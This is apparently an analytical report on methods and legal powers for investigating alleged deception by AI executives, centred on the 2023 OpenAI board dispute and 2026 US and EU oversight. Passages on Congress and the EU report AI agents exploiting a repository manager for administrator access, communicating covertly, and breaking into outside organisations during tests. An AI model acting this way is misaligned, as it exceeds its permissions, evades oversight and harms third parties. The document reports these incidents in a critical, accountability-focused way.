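Toner has made other allegations about her time on the board, and each needs different evidence. She has said that Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, Silicon UK reported. She also said that he lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024).

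| Alleged conduct | What could refute it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the board that a committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one | Board minutes; the committee's dated decisions | He confused "submitted" with "approved" |
| Releasing ChatGPT without telling the board | Emails and board papers from before the launch | Managers expected a minor research preview |
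| Not disclosing that he owned the Startup Fund | His conflict-of-interest declarations; board papers on the fund | He held it in name only and thought the directors knew |
| Lying to directors to remove Toner | Directors' messages from October 2023; the people whose views he passed on | He passed on real complaints, or misunderstood them |

Witnesses largely agree about the ChatGPT launch. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis has four children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and works for one of his companies, but her account of the launch matches Toner's.

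It is still unclear whether Altman was obliged to notify the board about ChatGPT. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of it through Twitter because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). She took this as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. It could also mean that the directors had tolerated the practice for so long that he thought they accepted it.

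To be testable, the allegation about Toner's seat must identify the specific statement that was allegedly false. Ilya Sutskever, who served on the board with her, testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had found her paper close to "obviously inappropriate", had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point had supported her leaving (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). So if Altman told other directors that Sutskever wanted her to go, that may have been true. If he attributed that wish to someone who had never expressed it, that person can tell investigators.

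Investigators should look for innocent explanations as hard as they look for lies. The speaker may have made a mistake, or used words that the listener understood differently. The statement may have been true when it was made, but no longer true a few days later. The witness's memory may also be wrong, particularly if a lawsuit has had everyone going over the same events for years.

Toner said that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for the board's concerns, and that this was why the directors took so long to act. A board can treat each such explanation as another claim to check. If an executive says that a colleague misunderstood him, a director can ask the colleague what the executive said. Five explanations that proved false would be much better evidence of dishonesty than five incidents that looked bad.

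### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Investigators can use testimony in Musk's lawsuit to break down Mira Murati's allegation that Altman misreported the legal department's view of a new model. By her account, Altman told her the model could skip OpenAI's deployment safety board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and confirmed that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026).

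Peters does not name the model, but the lawyers at Sutskever's deposition asked him about a matching dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. That dispute takes up a section of the memo Sutskever wrote for the board in 2023, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). According to Gizmodo, the memo included Kwon's answer to Murati that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The lower-case "sam" suggests Kwon typed this in a message at the time.

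| Point | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had decided the model could skip the safety board | Recalled | Murati's sworn testimony |
| Kwon's account differed from Altman's | Recalled, and apparently documented | Murati's testimony; Kwon's reported reply |
| The model went through the safety board | Recalled | Murati's testimony; Sutskever did not know |
| What any lawyer had told Altman beforehand | Not established | Messages between Altman and the lawyers could show it |
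| Altman intended to deceive | Denied | Altman's general denials under oath |

Sutskever's heading claims that Altman misdescribed Kwon's opinion and that he did so knowingly. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is thin, because Kwon would have been just as confused whether Altman had misunderstood a lawyer or made the opinion up.

Altman may have spoken to a different lawyer, which is one of several innocent explanations. Murati testified about "the legal department", while the memo mentions "Jason". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever did not remember. If someone else was giving the legal advice by then, Altman could have repeated it accurately even though Kwon disagreed. An investigator would ask Murati whether Altman named anyone, then question every lawyer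 who worked on the release.

Or a lawyer may have answered a narrower question. "No contract requires a review" can become "legal says we don't need a review" by the time it reaches a third person. Or the advice might have been about an earlier version of the model with fewer changes. In either case, there should be an email or a meeting between Altman and a lawyer shortly before he spoke to Murati, although OpenAI might claim privilege over what they discussed. If there was no contact, the innocent explanations become much harder to believe.

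Altman's conduct after Murati checked would also be informative. If he accepted the correction and told her to send the model for review, a mistake is more likely. If he knew what Kwon thought and still told someone else that the lawyers had cleared it, he could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

The statement was material because it could have led Murati to skip the review, even though she did not act on it. But by her account the safety board did examine the model, so the statement was at most an attempt to get around the review. An investigator who reported that GPT-4 Turbo was not reviewed would be contradicting the main witness.

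### Weighing witnesses and patterns

An investigator can use odds to track how much each witness adds. The investigator starts with the odds that a claim is true before hearing any witnesses, then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

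Suppose the prior odds that an allegation is true are 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and each witness's account is three times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false. Two independent witnesses raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second witness only repeats the first, her account adds no evidence, and the odds stay where the first witness's account put them, at 3 to 4, or 43%.

Under the usual civil standard of more likely than not, the claim succeeds in the first case and fails in the second. Many witnesses fall in between. A colleague who mostly heard about an incident from the first witness, but also noticed something odd herself that week, might have a ratio of 1.5. That gives odds of 9 to 8, or a probability of 53%.

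Nobody can measure these ratios for a real witness, so the result depends on guesses. The method can still expose mistakes about independence. DW reported that at the trial, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who said that Altman was not trustworthy. If each had a ratio of 3 and all seven were independent, odds of 1 to 4 would become about 547 to 1. Those odds are far too high, because some of the witnesses had discussed Altman with one another before his removal, and "not trustworthy" is a general opinion that each may have based on different events or on the same rumour.

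Several weak allegations can together make a stronger case than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. If a board has five independent incidents and thinks each is as likely to be innocent as not, the chance that all five are innocent is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If all five came from one colleague who tended to misread the executive, they could all be innocent for the same reason, and the chance would be far higher. Even a 3% chance would mean only that the executive probably lied at least once, which is much less than a "consistent pattern".

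How incidents are collected also matters. Imagine an honest executive who makes 5,000 factual statements to colleagues in a year and gets one in 500 wrong. A critic with access to everyone's messages could compile ten apparent lies. To tell this executive from a dishonest one, an investigator can check whether the errors usually helped the executive, whether he corrected them, and whether the same search of another executive's messages would turn up as many. The first test is unreliable if the critic kept only the errors that made the executive look bad.

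US courts generally do not let a party prove that someone lied on one occasion by showing that they are generally dishonest, though courts may admit other incidents to rule out a mistake. Boards have no such rule, so a director may reasonably give less benefit of the doubt to someone who has already misled the board, as long as the earlier incident is well established.

### What was in the Sutskever memo

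Sutskever's memo ran to 52 pages. He testified in his deposition that he first discussed his concerns with the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. By then, Sutskever had already concluded that the board should dismiss Altman. He had been considering it for at least a year and waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

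Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he testified that he "fully believed" what she told him. He had not checked much of it:

- On the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, he did not speak to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. In hindsight, he said, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there either, though he thought he knew at the time.
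- On alleged retaliation against Murati for her feedback to Altman, he did not speak to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo had been present at meetings between the two.
- On a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour, he relied on Murati's account of a conversation with Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

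When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He said he had not since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-board dispute, so he criticized his method but did not retract the accusation.

The memo adds almost nothing to Murati's own account of that dispute, so the odds in the example above would stay at 3 to 4. Kwon could have been an independent second witness, and any message in which he described his conversation with Altman would have been even better evidence.

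Other parts of the memo depend less on Murati's word. The memo reproduced texts between Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever thought these too had come from Murati, but Altman and Brockman wrote them, and an investigator could compare them with the originals on the two men's phones. Murati's choice of texts still matters, because the messages before and after them may change their meaning.

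Sutskever also said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, though Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of only his half of the episode. Murati testified similarly that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Contradictions like these are useful because an investigator can show that something is wrong without first working out the truth. But the investigator also needs the dates, because opposite promises made on the same afternoon are hard to explain innocently, while a month apart they may only show that Altman changed his mind.

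Sutskever's memo also included complaints unrelated to deception. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions that Dario Amodei had set while working at OpenAI. If that is accurate, it shows indecision. Mixing such complaints with allegations of lying makes a memo's central charge harder to assess.

### The testimony and Altman's reply

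Several of the people behind the 2023 decision testified under oath at the trial. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for removing Altman, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. She said the directors had seen a pattern in his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and that Sutskever's decision to confide in them was a starting point. Her evidence is partly independent of the memo because she knew first-hand what Altman had told the board about GPT-4 and how she had learned of ChatGPT. For his treatment of other executives, she relied on what they told her.

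Jurors also heard from McCauley about the decision to remove Altman. Atkins reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (2026) that a former director who had voted for the removal described a "toxic culture of lying" in prerecorded testimony. The phrase conveys how serious the director thought the problem was, but to test it, an investigator would have to ask what the lies were and who told them.

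Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others. She also testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. But Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Perhaps she discussed it without supporting it, or changed her mind when the company seemed about to collapse. Their messages from that autumn should show which. Neither possibility makes her account of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation false, because someone can believe that a chief executive misled her and still think his departure would do more harm.

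Sutskever's incentives are mixed too. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason not to damage the company with his testimony. In his deposition, he said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he had led the effort to remove Altman and had an interest in showing that he had good grounds. He later regretted his part in the removal and supported Altman's return, explaining that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

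Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, Wang reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). When Musk's lawyer put it to him that people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

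His denial is about his intent, so it could be true even if he told the directors something false about GPT-4, because he may have believed it. To test the denial, an investigator would need to know what he had read or heard about the committee's decisions before the board meeting. They cannot learn that from a general question such as "Are you completely trustworthy?", which opened the cross-examination.

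Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported after two weeks of testimony that neither side had yet produced a "smoking-gun document", and quoted the judge as saying that the trial depended on whom the jurors believed. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had deceived his board, because they decided the case on a filing deadline.

### What the board could have checked in 2023

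The directors did not need proof to remove Altman. Toner explained that all four who voted to do so had concluded that they "just couldn't believe" what he told them. But they also publicly accused him of a lack of candour, and then had to persuade staff that they were right. Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, was among those who pressed them for a fuller justification, and Altman was back within five days.

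The GPT-4 approvals were probably the directors' best claim. They had heard Altman's statement themselves, so they did not have to rely on Murati or Sutskever. They could have compared their minutes and notes with the committee's decisions, and if Hagey's account is right, Toner had already found the discrepancy. The board could have given staff one specific, clear example by showing them what Altman had told it and what the committee had approved, even if it could not prove that he knew the statement was false.

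Other checks would also have revealed little about the directors' suspicions. A director could have asked for a list of every model the safety board had reviewed that year and checked it for GPT-4 Turbo. Murati could have shown the directors the original messages on her devices, including those before and after each screenshot. Board papers and Altman's conflict-of-interest declarations would have shown what he had disclosed about the Startup Fund.

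Interviews were riskier because Altman might learn of them. Sutskever did not send him the memo because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. Kwon was the most important witness on GPT-4 Turbo, but he worked for Altman and might have told him about the board's questions. The memo suggested that the board speak to other people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up on this, and did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to the people he was asked about. They may have made inquiries without telling him, and Toner has said that executives gave the board evidence directly.

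The directors could have reduced the risk by doing the interviews quickly. An outside lawyer could have interviewed Kwon and Yoon separately on the same morning and asked Altman about the specific incidents that afternoon, before any vote. He would have had little time to influence the other witnesses, and the directors would have heard his explanations while they could still check them. If he had said that a lawyer told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review, they could have asked which lawyer and called that person the same day.

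Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience. Murati said the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". These criticisms of how the board reached its decision don't establish whether its suspicions were correct.

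## Legal powers and agreements that give investigators access

The directors who doubted Altman in 2023 could have asked for the safety committee's records because they governed the company that held those records. An outsider needs either the company's agreement or a legal power that overrides its refusal. The seven routes below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a company to refuse. They describe US law, except for the entries on the EU.

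| Route | Who can use it | Trigger | What it reaches | How a company can resist | Penalty for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Anyone the company chooses | The company's agreement | Whatever the company offers | Refuse, redact or stop | Often none, unless the lie is to a government body, investors or consumers |
| Contract | Auditors, evaluators, investors, customers | The conditions in the contract | What the contract lists | Read the terms narrowly | Damages for breach or fraud |
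| Shareholder inspection | Shareholders | A proper purpose, such as a credible suspicion of wrongdoing | Mainly minutes and board papers | Dispute the purpose | Court sanctions |
| Civil discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | A claim that survives early dismissal | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | Object, claim privilege, settle | Prosecution for perjury; losing the case |
| Legislative subpoena | Congressional committees | A legislative purpose | Documents and testimony | Negotiate, delay, dispute the purpose | Up to five years in prison |
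| Regulatory demand | Agencies and attorneys general | A possible breach of a law they enforce | Documents, written answers and often testimony; in the EU, also the model | Ask to narrow it; make the agency go to court | Up to five years in prison for lying to a US federal agency; in the EU, a fine on the company |
| Criminal search | Police and prosecutors | Probable cause and a judge's warrant | Whatever the warrant names, without notice | Challenge it afterwards | Up to five years in prison, or 20 for destroying records |

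### Consent, contract and the White House accord

A developer can give outsiders access without any law requiring it, as OpenAI did when it admitted METR's staff after the Hugging Face attack, but it can also limit that access. The news digest *Nvidia's Board Investigates Its Own Founder* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to show the British MP Liam Byrne the unredacted text of a METR report, telling him that the redacted material would help its rivals move faster. Byrne asked to see it in confidence by 11 December, and took the refusal as an argument for legislation. Anthropic's commercial reason may be genuine, but Byrne cannot check that the redactions cover only trade secrets.

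A contract is a stronger basis for access than voluntary cooperation because the company has to honour it even after relations worsen. An auditor's contract may name the systems the auditor can inspect, and an investor's contract may entitle the investor to regular reports. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract, and it may not cover an event that nobody foresaw.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on companies' promises to give outside auditors access. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Each company promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each also promised a board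 committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

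If an executive tells the board that a safety control works, an auditor who has tested the control can give the directors a second account. Such an account would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. But the accord does not give outside investigators the right to see the auditor's report or to learn what the auditor asked for and did not get.

The promise could still matter in court. For example, if a company tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls, when the auditor never had access to them, a consumer-protection agency can test that claim because it is specific and public.

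California Attorney General Rob Bonta had legal power behind him when he negotiated the state's October 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, because he supervises charitable assets in California and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Bonta agreed not to oppose the change.

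In return, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt a model's release. The committee's chair is not on the business's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. OpenAI also promised Bonta advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms mostly give information to the committee rather than to Bonta. If executives give the business's directors a false account of a safety test, the committee's chair may receive the same account. Eleven months after signing the memorandum, Bonta still needed a subpoena to ask OpenAI about safety incidents.

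### What shareholders can inspect

The main businesses of OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law largely determines which company records their shareholders can see. Under section 220 of the state's corporation law, a shareholder must demand the records in good faith and for a proper purpose, and describe both the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity". Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

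Before 2025, Delaware courts sometimes ordered companies to produce executives' emails when formal records could not answer a shareholder's questions. In March 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' inspection rights largely to a list of formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials directors received in connection with actions they took, and questionnaires on directors' independence. To get anything else, a shareholder must normally show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are necessary and essential.

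The change makes deception much harder for a shareholder to prove. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that a model has passed its safety review, and the directors approve its release. The shareholder can probably get the minutes and the slide the directors saw, which show what the chief executive told them. But the best evidence that the chief executive knew the claim was false might be an earlier message in which a researcher told the chief executive that nobody had done the review, and that message is not on the list. If the directors heard an update but took no action, the company could argue that even the slide is not on the list.

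Directors can examine any company records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. A director who suspects an executive of lying can therefore demand emails that a shareholder now struggles to get, although the demand may alert the executive.

### Private lawsuits and *Musk v. OpenAI*

Civil discovery can give investigators the messages that section 220 mostly excludes. Once a US lawsuit survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers can also subpoena people outside the dispute, such as former employees. A party that hides or destroys evidence risks sanctions, and in extreme cases the judge can decide the case against it.

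Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much evidence a private claimant can bring into the open. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, accused the company, Altman and Greg Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at his expense). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. The case produced Sutskever's deposition and sworn testimony from Murati and former directors, and it made entries from Brockman's private journal public. OpenAI complained that Musk's side quoted the journal selectively, which readers can check only where the surrounding entries are also public.

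The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. After the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she agreed with their conclusions, according to Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), an interview with lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft.

Some of the most important evidence on timing concerned what Musk knew, not whether Altman was honest. Microsoft's lawyers argued that Musk could have sued years earlier, reminding jurors of his 2020 tweet that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. A claimant who suspects deception but waits to sue can therefore lose the chance to have a court decide whether it happened.

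The jurors did not rule on the merits, but OpenAI's lawyers, who had just won the case, read more into the verdict. Sarah Eddy told Litigation Daily that the argument about time limits largely overlapped with OpenAI's defence on the merits, and that the jury agreed with it. Her colleague William Savitt said that only Musk had testified that Altman and Brockman made him false promises in 2017 and 2018.

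Even if Musk had sued in time, the verdict might not have settled the dispute over Altman's candour. The jurors would have had to decide whether OpenAI held Musk's donations on conditions that it later broke, and they could have ruled either way regardless of whether they believed Altman had been honest with his board. The board's experience with Altman mattered at the trial mainly because it bore on his credibility as a witness.

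When the interview appeared on 22 May, Musk had asked permission to appeal before the rest of the case ended, and OpenAI had opposed the request. Musk's antitrust and related claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were unresolved.

A private plaintiff also chooses what to look for. Musk's lawyers had no reason to spend time on a model's safety tests unless the tests helped his claims. Few people could afford such a case, and fewer have a legal right to bring one. Judges often let companies keep discovery material confidential before trial, and a settlement can keep it confidential permanently.

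Another lawsuit could uncover more of the technical evidence. Duball, citing *Wired*, describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law in connection with the Hugging Face attack. If the case survives early challenges, the plaintiffs can seek the testing records. However, they could win without investigating who misled whom, because they may not need to prove that an executive lied.

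### Congress

A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony without a legal claim of its own, but it needs a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to regulate the testing of AI agents. Its members can publish most of what they learn, which regulators often cannot do.

In September 2026 Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face attack. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes his allegations:

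- By May, OpenAI knew that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards.
- On 26 June, the agents found an exploit that gave them administrator access to a software repository manager, and they used it to leave messages for one another.
- Between 4 and 7 July, OpenAI's leaders rebuilt a compromised server and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

Hawley called this conduct reckless. His account is compatible with OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, because someone could know that agents had compromised a test server without knowing that they had broken into another company. An investigator testing Hawley's third allegation would need to find out who approved the restart and what that person had read beforehand.

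A letter from a subcommittee chair is only a request. The questions that House Democrats sent OpenAI in October were also only requests, because members of the minority party cannot issue a subpoena on their own. If a company defies a Senate subpoena, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it. Either chamber can also seek prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is weaker when the administration does not share the committee's concerns.

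Lying to Congress carries a heavier penalty than refusing to answer. The federal false-statements law covers authorised committee investigations even when the witness is not under oath, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The difference gives a company's lawyers a reason to send answers that are true but incomplete.

A subpoena makes omissions harder because it lets investigators demand the original documents. According to Duball, the *New York Times* report about staff warnings at OpenAI drew on company emails. A committee could demand those emails and the replies to them instead of relying on OpenAI's description.

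### US regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, to obtain documents, written answers and sworn testimony without first having proof of wrongdoing. In an ordinary deception case, the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, so it can more easily establish that a company misled the public than that an executive lied.

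An FTC spokesperson confirmed in mid-October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand runs to 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can test an allegation of deception by comparing what a company told the public in its marketing materials with its incident records.

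On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. A demand for evidence does not mean the FTC has made a finding against either company.

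Curi also noted that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had warned investors that the government might continue to scrutinise it disproportionately. A regulator that is independent of the executives it questions can still choose them for political reasons. Those reasons may explain why it requested emails from one company and not another, but they do not make the emails less authentic.

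A company generally has 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the FTC refuses, it must still persuade a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so when the investigation falls within the agency's authority and the material is reasonably relevant. The FTC must keep much of what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

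State attorneys general have similar powers. Bonta can ask a California court to enforce his subpoena to OpenAI, and his November lawsuit also lets him use civil discovery.

### State laws on false statements

California's SB 53 bars any developer that has trained a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year, it must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

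The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive's sincere belief therefore does not protect the company if nobody took reasonable care to check it. Investigators do not have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply to the larger developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The company pays them, not the executive who spoke. The ban does not specify an audience, but a court might not treat a chief executive's private remark to the board as a statement by the company.

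SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report many of the more than 80 incidents that Bonta says it admitted to his office.

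The law lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. These requirements could be especially useful to a later investigator, who could subpoena the missing passages and compare them with the developer's explanation.

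New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and may not cover statements that companies made before then. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an AI oversight office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

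### The EU AI Act

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it can demand access to their documents and models. Its AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and the deadline. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Lawyers can reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

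Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself in two situations, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It can do so when the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks across the EU from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access through an API (an interface through which programs use the model) or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

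The penalties are much larger than California's. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information and refusing access for an evaluation among the grounds for a fine. Negligence is enough, so the Commission could fine a company for sending a list of incidents that was incomplete because nobody had checked it.

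The Commission first used these powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, after which the company risks a fine.

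The requests about the summer's attacks came in October and covered both the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked both companies to report all instances in which models had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to these requests.

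OpenAI's answer could help test Bonta's allegation about its undisclosed incidents. If the company gave Brussels a much shorter list than it gave California, it would have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, because "breached containment" and "lost control" don't necessarily describe the same events. The two authorities would also need a lawful way to compare answers that each may have to keep confidential.

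The Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. No public record showed that the Commission had used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models over these incidents.

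Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened in tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The Commission might argue that this assessment must include internal tests. The companies could answer that the duty begins only when a model reaches the market. If they won, the Commission would have a weak legal basis for demanding records of those tests.

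Articles 91 and 92 do not let the Commission search offices or make a chief executive testify under oath. The Commission could fine only the company for a misleading reply, and could do so without establishing which employee knew that the reply was wrong.

### Criminal searches

Criminal investigators have the strongest power to secure evidence before anyone can alter it. To get a search warrant in the United States, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that a crime occurred and that evidence of it is in a particular place. The warrant must describe what they can seize. They can then arrive without notice and copy phones, laptops and servers, and the company can challenge the search only afterwards.

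Prosecutors often use grand jury subpoenas, which do not require probable cause. A company cannot withhold its records by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because only people have that right, though an executive can invoke it when questioned.

A broken promise or poor safety practice may not be a crime, so many allegations about AI executives will never justify a warrant. Lying to a regulator or destroying records to obstruct an investigation could justify one. If prosecutors decide not to bring charges, they may keep much of their evidence secret.

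### How privilege limits these powers

Even investigators with compulsory powers usually have to respect legal privilege. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A separate protection covers material that lawyers or their clients prepare because they expect litigation, although an opponent who badly needs the facts in it can sometimes get them.

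Attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer, but not the facts in them. An executive cannot hide a failed safety test by emailing the result to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Investigators can still demand the test record and ask the executive what the result was. A general counsel's views on business questions are not privileged, so companies and investigators argue over whether a lawyer who commented on a model's release was giving legal or business advice.

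A company owns the privilege over its lawyers' advice, so its current leaders decide whether to waive it. A former executive such as Murati cannot waive it for OpenAI. The board's power to do so is one reason a special committee may be able to see advice that a court cannot order the company to reveal.

In US litigation, a party that withholds documents generally has to list them in a privilege log, usually with dates, authors and recipients. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, such a log could show whether Altman exchanged messages with a lawyer shortly before he spoke to Murati, without revealing the advice. If OpenAI defended his statement by citing what a lawyer had told him, a court would probably make it disclose the advice, because a party generally cannot use legal advice as a defence and keep it secret.

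Privilege also fails when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. The investigator needs some evidence of this before a judge will apply the exception, and the best evidence may be in the documents the company is withholding.

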